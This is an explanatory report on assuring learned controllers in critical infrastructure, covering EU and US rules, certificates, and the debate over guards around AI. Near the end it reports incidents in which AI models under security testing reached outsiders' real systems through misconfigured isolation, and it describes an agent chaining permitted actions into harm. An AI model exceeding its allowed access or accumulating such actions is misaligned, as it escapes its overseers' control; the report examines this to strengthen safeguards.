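The boiler's owners should ask the supplier for a written classification of the controller, with reasons, and check that it mentions the trip. If the supplier relies on the trip to keep the controller out of the high-risk class, removing or weakening the trip later would undermine the classification.

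### The documents and who checks them

The *provider*, usually the supplier, carries most of the duties. A plant that develops its own controller is the provider too. For a high-risk system, the main documents are:

| Document | What it would contain for the invented controller |
|---|---|
| Risk management file | Hazards such as a sudden load drop, and the measures against them |
| Technical documentation | Purpose, design, training data and test results |
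| Instructions for use | Operating domain, accuracy, known failures and how operators should supervise it |
| Quality management system | Who approves data, tests, releases and corrections |
| Monitoring plan | How the provider will collect and review experience from service |
| EU declaration of conformity | The provider's signed statement that the system meets the Act |

The system must also log events automatically. The plant's owner must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the AI, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a failure seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it.

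On the infrastructure route, the provider may assess itself. It checks its quality management system against the Act, checks the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk AI, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs the declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system with the national authority. Among the uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's amendment.

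The product route follows the existing procedure for the product, with the AI requirements added. For large boilers and the devices that protect them, that procedure usually involves a *notified body*, an organization that a government has authorized to assess products. If a neural network decided when to trip the boiler's burner, it would probably be high-risk on both routes. Under the amendment, the product procedure would then apply, so the notified body would have to examine the AI.

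Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonized standards, meaning European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The amendment keeps this option for products containing AI, but only if the standards, or common specifications adopted in their place, cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, and no complete set exists yet.

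Self-assessment is quicker, and ONR's experience in the nuclear sector suggests that assessors who understand both AI and industrial plants are scarce. But self-assessment lets the company selling the controller judge its own evidence. A buyer could make up for this by having an independent engineer read the technical documentation before signing the contract.

The provider can also test a high-risk system in real conditions before the assessment, normally for six months, with one possible six-month extension. Even a full year without a fault would be too short to support the boiler's assumed rate of one dangerous command a year, because that takes three years of faultless operation.

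An update can require a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For AI that keeps learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This makes continued learning legally possible, but the provider has to describe and assess the changes before they happen.

### Changing a controller's purpose

Suppose the boiler's supplier sells its software only for saving fuel, and the owners later use the software's pressure forecast to decide when to shut the burner down. The owners have then given the software a safety function, which may make it a high-risk system and make them its provider, with all the duties listed above.

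Under the European Union's amended rules, the original supplier must normally help the new provider by handing over enough technical documentation for an assessment, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the manual includes such a statement, the owners could be responsible for a model whose training data they have no right to see.

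### Dates and exemptions for older systems

The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for infrastructure by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. These dates now apply:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for infrastructure safety components |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment; AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |
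| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a boiler controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical units in 2029 without an AI Act assessment.

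This spares owners from recertifying working equipment, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to change a design. A supplier that finds a weakness in an exempt controller may have to put the corrected version through the full procedure. Whether retraining alone counts as a significant change will depend on what it alters. A controller bought after the deadline may not meet the new requirements, so buyers should ask when the first unit of that model went on sale.

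### One harmonized standard so far

A provider that follows a harmonized standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, shows that these standards have been slow to appear. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August.

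EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the presumption of conformity began only on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development that month.

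EN 18286 applies to every sector. It can help show that the boiler's supplier has a sound procedure for testing and releasing models, but it does not specify how accurate or robust a boiler controller must be. Suppliers still have to justify their own methods for accuracy and robustness.

Outsiders also have difficulty following the development of EU standards for AI. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. This affects plant owners because the details of the standards may determine what evidence their suppliers have to produce.

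### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a notified body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning, has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensures a safety function. The same rule applies when such a system is built into a machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

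Suppose the heating plant bought a camera system that stops a crane when someone walks beneath the load. If the system kept learning to recognize people, it would need the outside assessment even if its maker followed every available standard. The maker could choose examination of a sample followed by production checks, approval of its full quality system, or examination of each unit. An AI that only planned the crane's most efficient route would not fall under this rule, because it would not perform a safety function.

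The wording is less clear for a network that stops learning before sale. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes a component that changes during use, but "partially" and the reference to machine learning could be read to cover this kind of network too. Its maker should settle the question with the authorities before relying on self-assessment.

The regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and requires that the machine can be corrected at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year. These requirements resemble the boiler's action limits and logs more than most of the AI Act's paperwork does.

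Until 2026, AI in machinery was due to come directly under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations to avoid this overlap. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The change does not cover pressure equipment, so the boiler remains directly under the AI Act in so far as it is pressure equipment.

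### Compulsory rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent classification of infrastructure AI. NERC's reliability standards are mandatory on the bulk electric grid, and they apply to computers according to their effect on the grid, whether or not those computers run AI. An operator can comply with the cyber security standards without showing that its AI gives good advice.

NERC also requires organizations that run the bulk grid to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI can advise these operators, but the certificate is evidence only of the operator's competence, not the software's. NERC has also studied the use of AI in real-time operation, but only reliability standards are binding on operators.

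States mostly regulate local distribution. In 2026, New York ordered 12 utilities to report how they use AI. Regulators can use such reports to see where AI controls equipment and where it only drafts documents, but filing a report does not get the listed systems approved.

Chemical plants have stricter duties. If a plant holds more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals, the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA requires a hazard analysis, a written procedure for managing changes and a safety review before significantly modified processes start up. These rules do not mention AI, but a plant would ordinarily have to assess the installation of a learned controller as a change. OSHA also requires equipment to follow recognized good engineering practice and accepts the US version of IEC 61511 as an example, so this nominally voluntary safety standard can become hard to avoid.

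Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. This certification is the utility's own statement that it completed the assessment and does not mean that the agency has approved the controls.

Executive orders, such as those on infrastructure security, instruct federal agencies, so a private plant usually has to comply only when an agency turns the instruction into a rule, a contract term or a condition of funding.

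### The December 2025 guidance

The most specific advice for operators in several countries is voluntary. Nine agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025:

- United States: CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center
- Australia: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre
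- Canada: the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Germany: the Federal Office for Information Security
- The Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom: their national cyber security centres

Its first principle is to understand AI, including its risks, its development and the training staff need. The second is to consider whether AI is the right choice for the task, and CISA advises owners to check first whether an established technology would do. The third is to set up governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, tests and audits. The fourth is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

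The document imposes no requirements and does not override existing law, but a plant can make parts of it binding by writing them into a purchase contract. A useful clause would require the supplier to report ordinary security flaws and any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

The agencies acknowledge that AI systems "may not meet the rigorous safety standards" that critical infrastructure requires. They note that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT and that AI decisions can be hard to trace in an audit. They also leave open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT. The three technical documents they recommend, from the European standards body ETSI, all concern security, so they do not fill the gap in safety standards.

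A worked example in the guidance shows how an assessment can miss a hazard. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The stated risk is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example requires "reliable" detection but sets no limit on missed failures, which are more dangerous than early replacement if staff reduce their own inspections. An owner who copies the template should add such a limit.

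### What different certificates examine

| Certificate | What assessors examine | What remains open for the invented boiler |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Whether this controller is safe |
| IEC 62443 | Secure development, or a component's or system's resistance to attack | Whether commands are right when nobody is attacking |
| Functional safety (IEC 61508 or 61511) | A device, function or engineering process, often for a stated SIL | Anything outside the listed version, function and conditions |

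An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the least directly related to the plant. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that requires a harmonized standard such as EN 18286. Surve and colleagues tried to make ISO/IEC 42001 audits more useful for physical systems. Their method, CEDAR-42001, divides the standard's requirements into 159 questions. For each question, it keeps the auditor's verdict and adds a judgement of whether the practice is strong enough for the risk.

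For example, the boiler's supplier might have a written procedure for monitoring its AI, which could satisfy the auditor. CEDAR-42001 would also give separate scores from 0 to 4 for how well the supplier can trace the practice, carry it out, monitor it, improve it and connect it with other parts of the system. If the supplier wrote the procedure but never looked at data from working boilers, the low monitoring score would cap the overall rating. The method would then identify the affected part of the system and recommend a next step, such as testing the controller.

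This explains why most of the conforming entries in the study's fictional vehicle fleet fell short of high assurance, though results from an invented fleet provide little evidence about real companies. The method also relies entirely on what the audit records contain. Engineers can use it to find a weak practice, but they still have to test whether the boiler's controller handles a load drop.

Security certificates apply more directly to the equipment. ISASecure, a certification scheme based on IEC 62443, covers suppliers' development processes, components and systems, and in 2026 it added a certification for high-criticality components. For a component running a learned controller, relevant checks would include whether an intruder could load a false model file. An authorized engineer could still load a genuine file containing a badly trained model without making the component less secure.

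If a product meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, the authorities also treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that requirement. The product must still meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

### Certificates for products that contain machine learning

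Functional-safety certificates from bodies such as TÜV SÜD or TÜV Rheinland are the most relevant to a burner trip, but they may not cover the machine learning in a product. For example, a certified industrial computer might run an uncertified neural network. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 permits this, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a "SIL 2 platform for AI" even if the assessors had examined only the processor, its diagnostics and its basic software.

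The certificate and the report or safety manual it refers to should answer these questions about the boiler:

| Question | An answer that covers the AI | An answer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assessors examine? | The trained network and the equipment running it | The processor and operating system |
| Which version? | A named set of model parameters | "Version 3 and later" |
| Which safety function? | Trips the burner on high pressure | "Suitable for safety applications" |
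| Under what conditions? | Stated loads, fuels, sensors and response times | No operating domain |
| Against which requirements? | A named standard and edition, plus the added criteria for AI | "Based on" a standard |

A development-process certificate would fail the first question even if the same body issued it. A certificate for a conventional monitor that keeps a neural network within limits would also fail, but it could be more useful to the boiler's owners because it would support the protection they rely on.

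Where the law allows it, the boiler's owners could approve the learned controller themselves, as ENEOS Materials did for its distillation column. Their engineers would then have to sign off on the controller's demand rate, because no certificate in the table above establishes it.

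## Where boundaries alone are not enough

If the boiler's owners approve the learned controller themselves, most of their case will rest on equipment outside the controller: the PLC's limits, the runtime monitor, the burner trip and the relief valve. Engineers disagree about whether that is enough. Some think these boundaries are the only part of such a plant that anyone can honestly vouch for, while others point to kinds of harm the boundaries would not prevent.

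### The case for guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the traditional rule that engineers should not depend on a critical component unless they understand its behaviour almost completely. They think nobody can understand complex AI that well, so they would trust it as little as possible and surround it with *guards*, simpler components that engineers do understand. The safety claim then depends on the guards, which on the invented boiler include the monitor and the burner trip.

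A later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), argues more bluntly that the shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", meaning attempts to make the model itself trustworthy, goes in the wrong direction. One of its reasons is that a large language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects, and further training cannot remove them all. If a model has 10,000 defects that each cause an error once in 10,000 years, together they cause one error a year. Fixing 100 of them lowers the rate by only 1%, and developers will then wait about a year for the next error to reveal another defect.

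With guards, engineers can avoid this search. A plant has a definite purpose, so they can list the harms to prevent and work out how reliable each guard has to be, as they did for the burner trip. The argument for guards is weaker for a general-purpose language model that acts through software tools. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for such a system.

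### The case for assuring the AI as well

The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthy" perspective, is that assurance requires evidence about the AI itself. Ladkin calls an adaptive controller "one of the main actors" in a system's safety, because its commands go to the actuators. A guard blocks the worst commands but leaves every choice within its limits to the AI, including choices that affect how often the safety trip activates.

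A guard also needs accurate information about its surroundings. In March 2018 an experimental automated Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. A guard that used the same classification would have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards cannot perceive their surroundings without AI, and that engineers then need both approaches. This is less of a problem in process plants, where instruments such as pressure transmitters work without a neural network.

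Verification tools have settled every standard check on the small ACAS Xu networks. These results provide far more knowledge than anyone has about an untested black box, though not complete understanding. The claim that nobody can understand the AI is therefore also too strong for small controllers, but it still looks right for AI agents built on language models.

Much of the dispute therefore comes down to which plants have adequate guards.

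### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A guard that checks one command at a time can miss harm that accumulates over many commands. Suppose an AI agent at the boiler house may reschedule maintenance. It postpones the yearly test of the burner trip by a year because the technician is busy, and later does the same with the relief valve. Each change is within its permissions. But hidden faults now last twice as long in both devices, so both probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) double, and the expected rupture rate becomes

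1 × 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.00008 a year,

four times the tolerable rate.

The learned controller could do something similar with the fire. The PLC lets it raise the firing rate from 40% to 80% in 20 minutes. If lowering it again takes four minutes, the controller could complete 60 such swings a day without breaking a limit or bringing the pressure near 20 bar. Each swing heats and cools the metal. If the boiler's makers designed it for 10,000 swings, about one a day for 25 years, the controller would use them up in less than six months.

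Engineers cannot solve this by reviewing sequences in advance. An agent with only 20 permitted actions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five.

Boundaries can check the state of the plant instead of the action. The Simplex argument already does this, because the order of commands does not matter if every accepted command leaves the boiler in a recoverable state. The owners could apply the same idea to maintenance, with a rule in the scheduling software that no protection test may be postponed past its due date without an engineer's signature. To protect the metal, the PLC could count the swings and return the boiler to conventional control after the second one in a day. Both rules are simple to test and require no knowledge of the AI.

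This works well for quantities that somebody has thought to track, but it does not protect against harm that builds up in a quantity nobody measures.

### Hazards that the boundaries omit

The learned controller might learn to save fuel by running the heating network cooler at night. The firing rate would stay above its 30% minimum and the pressure would be low, so neither the monitor nor the trip would act. But hot-water tanks in the buildings on the network would cool to a temperature at which Legionella bacteria can grow. Someone showering in a hospital a kilometre away could be infected because the engineers set boundaries only for the boiler.

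Defenders of guards can reply that assuring the AI would not have helped, because its developers would have worked from the same list of hazards and tested the controller against the same incomplete requirements. On this view, the remedy is a better hazard analysis, for example with STPA, which starts from the losses analysts want to prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call for new methods of hazard analysis and warn that the boundary of an AI system may be wider than its designers expect.

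The reply is mostly right, but it omits the fact that training a controller tends to find savings wherever the objective and the limits leave room, whereas a conventional loop cannot discover that cooler water saves fuel. The engineers can use this to find missing hazards. Before live control, they could run the learned controller in simulation for a whole winter and compare every recorded quantity, including those without limits, with a winter under the conventional loop. A drop of eight degrees in the night-time water temperature would stand out, though somebody who knows the buildings would still have to recognize why it matters.

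This comparison provides evidence about the AI's behaviour, although it is likely to lead to a new boundary. An owner who treated the controller purely as an untrusted box would have no reason to collect that evidence.

### Wrong advice that looks right

Guards are good at rejecting impossible values. They are much less useful against the plausible but wrong answers that Adelard classes as undetectable.

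In a 2026 review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Thapa and colleagues describe how a grid operator who accepts an AI assistant's unsafe switching advice could disrupt the grid without any single component breaking. The action may change protection settings or the assumptions behind the generating schedule, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the same wrong information, which delays recovery.

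Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some tasks need AI to produce a solution that traditional software can then check. For example, an AI might search thousands of options for a switching plan, but a conventional power-flow program can calculate whether the chosen plan would overload a line. The guard can then check the plan's effects instead of assessing whether the advice sounds sensible.

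Some advice has no such check. If an AI predicts that a pump bearing will last another three months, engineers can find out whether it is right only by waiting or opening the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers can test some outputs by running several copies of a model with slightly different inputs. Disagreement among the copies is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the copies learned from the same data and can share the same error.

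The weaker the guard, the more the safety claim depends on evidence about the AI itself. Suppose an AI gives 50 maintenance recommendations a week, or 2,600 a year, and 1% are dangerously wrong. A guard that catches 60% of these errors misses about ten a year. If the plant can tolerate only one a year and nobody can improve the guard, the AI's dangerous error rate has to fall to about 0.1%. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,000 representative recommendations without a dangerous error, and testers would need to know the right answer for each one.

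### Services that cannot simply stop

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* divides the claim about guards into two parts. The guards must detect when the system may be about to leave its permitted region, and there must be an effective action that brings it back. In many factories that action is to switch off, but in a power grid or a water supply, switching off may cause an accident.

The hypothetical boiler has this problem too. When the burner trip prevents a rupture, this counts as a success in the rupture calculation, but the hospital still loses its heating. That would happen about once in ten years with conventional control and about once a year with the learned controller. If the hospital can accept a loss of heat once in 20 years, a standby boiler has to start on at least 19 of every 20 occasions with the learned controller, compared with one in two under conventional control.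 A safety case that considers only excess pressure would leave out the standby boiler.

Where stopping is dangerous, engineers usually look for a way to run a reduced service. The PLC can return the boiler to the conventional loop, and a waterworks can run its pumps on a fixed timetable. This is adequate for many plants, provided staff have shown that the reduced service can last as long as it might be needed.

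A protective measure also has to start in time. Thapa and colleagues propose judging protective measures by *detection-to-containment latency*, the time from the first unsafe behaviour until people or equipment have contained it. This includes confirming the alarm, deciding what to do and checking that the action worked, so a fast detector may make little difference. Suppose an AI wrongly stops the pumps that fill a water tower. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes, the operator needs 20 to confirm it and 15 to get a decision, a technician takes 75 to reach the station and restart the pumps, and the flow takes another 20 to return to normal, for a total of 140 minutes. A tower with six hours of water would have plenty left, but one with two hours would run dry. Low pressure could then let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes and leave firefighters without water.

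A sudden imbalance on a power grid can become dangerous within seconds, too quickly for any procedure that depends on people. Automatic equipment has to respond, and its designers need to know beforehand what the AI might do.

Guards help least where no other controller can do the job. Operators at the ENEOS distillation column could take over by hand. But if some control surfaces failed on NASA's modified F-15 and the pilot needed the neural network, the pilot could not switch the aircraft off and might have no good ordinary controller to return to. Ladkin's requirement that an adaptive controller be accurate for every input in its operating envelope is severe, but it is hard to see what could replace that requirement in such a case. He cites a description of engineers who approached this for neural flight control by running large numbers of randomized simulations to cover the aircraft's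 possible states. These simulations provide evidence about the AI itself, but that evidence is limited by the simulator's accuracy.

### Two thousand sites with the same model

All the boundaries so far protect one plant from one AI. Suppose that 2,000 heating plants with electric boilers run the same version of a learned controller, which may change each plant's electrical load by 1 MW. A change of that size at one site has almost no effect on a national grid, so the limit looks sound. If every site raises its load at the same moment, the total is

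2,000 × 1 MW = 2,000 MW.

Planners have long secured Great Britain's grid against a sudden loss of up to 1,800 MW of supply. A sudden rise in demand unbalances the grid in the same way, so the 2,000 sites could exceed that figure by 200 MW without any of them breaking its own limit. Operators of the much larger Continental European grid plan their reserves around a loss of 3,000 MW, and the same sites could use up two-thirds of that margin.

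The danger depends on how closely the sites act together. Suppose each site is equally likely to raise or lower its load by 1 MW. If *n* is the number of sites and *ρ* the correlation between any two of them (0 if they act independently, 1 if they always do the same thing), the typical size of the combined change, measured as a standard deviation, is

√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*) MW.

| Correlation between sites | Typical combined change |
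|---|---|
| 0 | 45 MW |
| 0.01 | 205 MW |
| 0.1 | 634 MW |
| 1 | 2,000 MW |

Changes at independent sites largely cancel out, but even a correlation of 0.1 between sites makes the typical combined change 14 times larger. This is common-cause failure on a national scale, and testing a single site cannot reveal it.

A faulty update that every site installs at midnight could make all the sites change their load at once. So could a false electricity price or an error in a shared weather forecast. The monitors could also cause this. If a bad forecast made all 2,000 monitors hand control to the fallback at once, and each fallback controller changed the load by 1 MW, the protective action would itself cause a 2,000 MW disturbance. Thapa and colleagues warn of a similar "protective system paradox", in which AI-driven protection amplifies a disturbance instead of damping it.

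Their review describes how one compromised model, service or update channel can affect many otherwise unconnected operators, and how software can spread a failure faster than people can investigate it. The review acknowledges that the evidence for such cascades is thin. Of the sources it coded, 157 address what AI adds to attack and defence, but only 23 address how failures spread between systems. The fleet calculation is similarly limited because it gives the largest change that the permissions allow, but not how likely that change is.

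For high-risk or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment as the default. One of its aims is to keep the "consequence radius" small, meaning how far the effects of a failure can reach. The fleet shows that 2,000 small radii can add up to a large one, so someone has to bound the total too. Conventional equipment can do much of this:

- Each PLC waits for a random time of up to 30 minutes before it carries out a large change that is not urgent. The same 2,000 MW then arrives at about 67 MW a minute, which gives the grid's operators time to respond.
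- The supplier sends each update to 100 sites first, so a bad version can move only 100 MW before anyone has had a chance to notice.
- The grid operator limits how much load may depend on one model, one forecast or one update server.

The random delay must not apply to the burner trip or to urgent reductions in the fire. It also does not apply to the return to conventional control, which may be urgent, so the fallback controller should start at the current load and change it slowly.

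These measures are cheap, but the owner of a single plant has little reason to pay for them because each owner sees only their own 1 MW. A safety case for the fleet needs to include how many sites run each version, which the supplier knows, and how large a change the grid can absorb, which the grid operator knows. An owner is unlikely to have either figure.

### Boundaries that exist only on paper

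Arguments for guards assume that the guards are in place. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models, during security tests, gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but in each case a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had been in place as intended, but it regards isolation as only one of several necessary layers.

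Finding the error afterwards was slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August.

In a plant, someone has to verify the boundary as installed, because the drawings may show no route from the controller to the safety network when one exists. A test before start-up helps, but it can't catch a firewall port that a technician opens the following week. The boiler's owners could run a small program on the learned controller's computer that tries to reach the safety zone every hour and reports the result. The PLC would withdraw the controller's permission if an attempt succeeded or a report failed to arrive. The program has to run independently of the AI, and the owners should occasionally open a harmless test route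 to confirm that the program raises the alarm.

People can also disable a guard on purpose. The car in the Tempe accident left the factory with Volvo's automatic braking, but this was switched off on the day of the crash. Ladkin notes that the car relied instead on Uber's replacement, which reacted only at the last instant. A safety argument that assumed Volvo's system was active would not have applied to the car as it was operated that day.

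### When boundaries are enough

Adelard sorts possible nuclear uses of AI into four categories, based on how much the AI's failures matter and whether the surrounding plant can contain them.

| Category | Adelard's examples | Main support for the safety claim | What has to be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Maintenance forecasts, alarm sorting, chat assistants | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions | Attention to lost skills; checks on any design work the AI does |
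| Safety-related, and the plant can bound it | Control within hard limits; an AI trip with a conventional backup | Guards and monitors that catch most failures | Evidence of the AI's reliability and its known limitations |
| Safety-related, and hard to bound | An autonomous AI with a safe state, cross-checked by a simpler model | Failures have tolerable consequences | Study of whether the simpler model can act as a monitor; more evidence about the main AI and its data |
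| Safety-critical, under tight constraints | No example given | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Restrictions on the type of AI; effective human supervision |

Boundaries alone can support the claim about direct effects only in the first category, and only after the owners have shown that the AI cannot interfere. Even where the plant can limit the AI, Adelard wants research to build confidence in the model itself. This is stricter than treating the AI as an untrusted box. It seems justified, because a guard with a known failure rate gives a known level of safety only if someone also knows how often the AI's behavior will require the guard to act.

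The third category raises the question of whether one AI may guard another. Adelard would consider letting a simpler, explainable model, such as a decision tree, veto the main model's outputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* prefers guards without AI, because AI could make a guard's behaviour impossible to verify and a guard needs more assurance than the part it watches. Bloomfield and Rushby allow AI checkers that differ from the main model and are demonstrably more reliable. A small decision tree, which engineers can read line by line, is compatible with all three positions, while a second large language model would have difficulty meeting any of them.

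The hypothetical boiler belongs in the second category for excess pressure, because the pressure is easy to measure, the conventional loop can take over, and the trip and relief valve do not depend on the AI. The owners still need evidence for the assumed demand rate, and counting trips during limited live control would supply some of it.

The same controller is harder to classify when it runs the hospital's heat supply. A shut-down boiler is safe for the people in the boiler house but not for the patients, so the owners cannot justify weak monitoring by pointing to a safe state. They could install a standby boiler, which would give the heating system a safe fallback and return the case to the second category. Otherwise they would have to justify the controller much as Adelard would justify a safety-critical one. Adelard warns that the restrictions on safety-critical uses may be so strict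 that the AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment. If the controller's only benefit is a lower fuel bill, the standby boiler or the old control loop would probably be the better choice.

An AI that balances a national grid would be even harder to assure, because it acts too fast for humans to approve its actions, its mistakes may look reasonable, and the grid cannot be safely switched off. If engineers cannot provide a conventional fallback that is fast enough, they will need strong evidence about the AI itself, and Adelard considers current methods for producing that evidence immature. In its plan for the nuclear industry, Adelard expects the first low-integrity uses of AI within one to five years and critical uses within three to ten, depending on demand and the pace of research.

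Adelard's categories describe one deployment at a time. All 2,000 heating plants could fall into the second category, each with a sound safety case, and together still move more power than the British grid can withstand. To close this gap, a regulator could begin by asking suppliers how many megawatts each version of their software can move.
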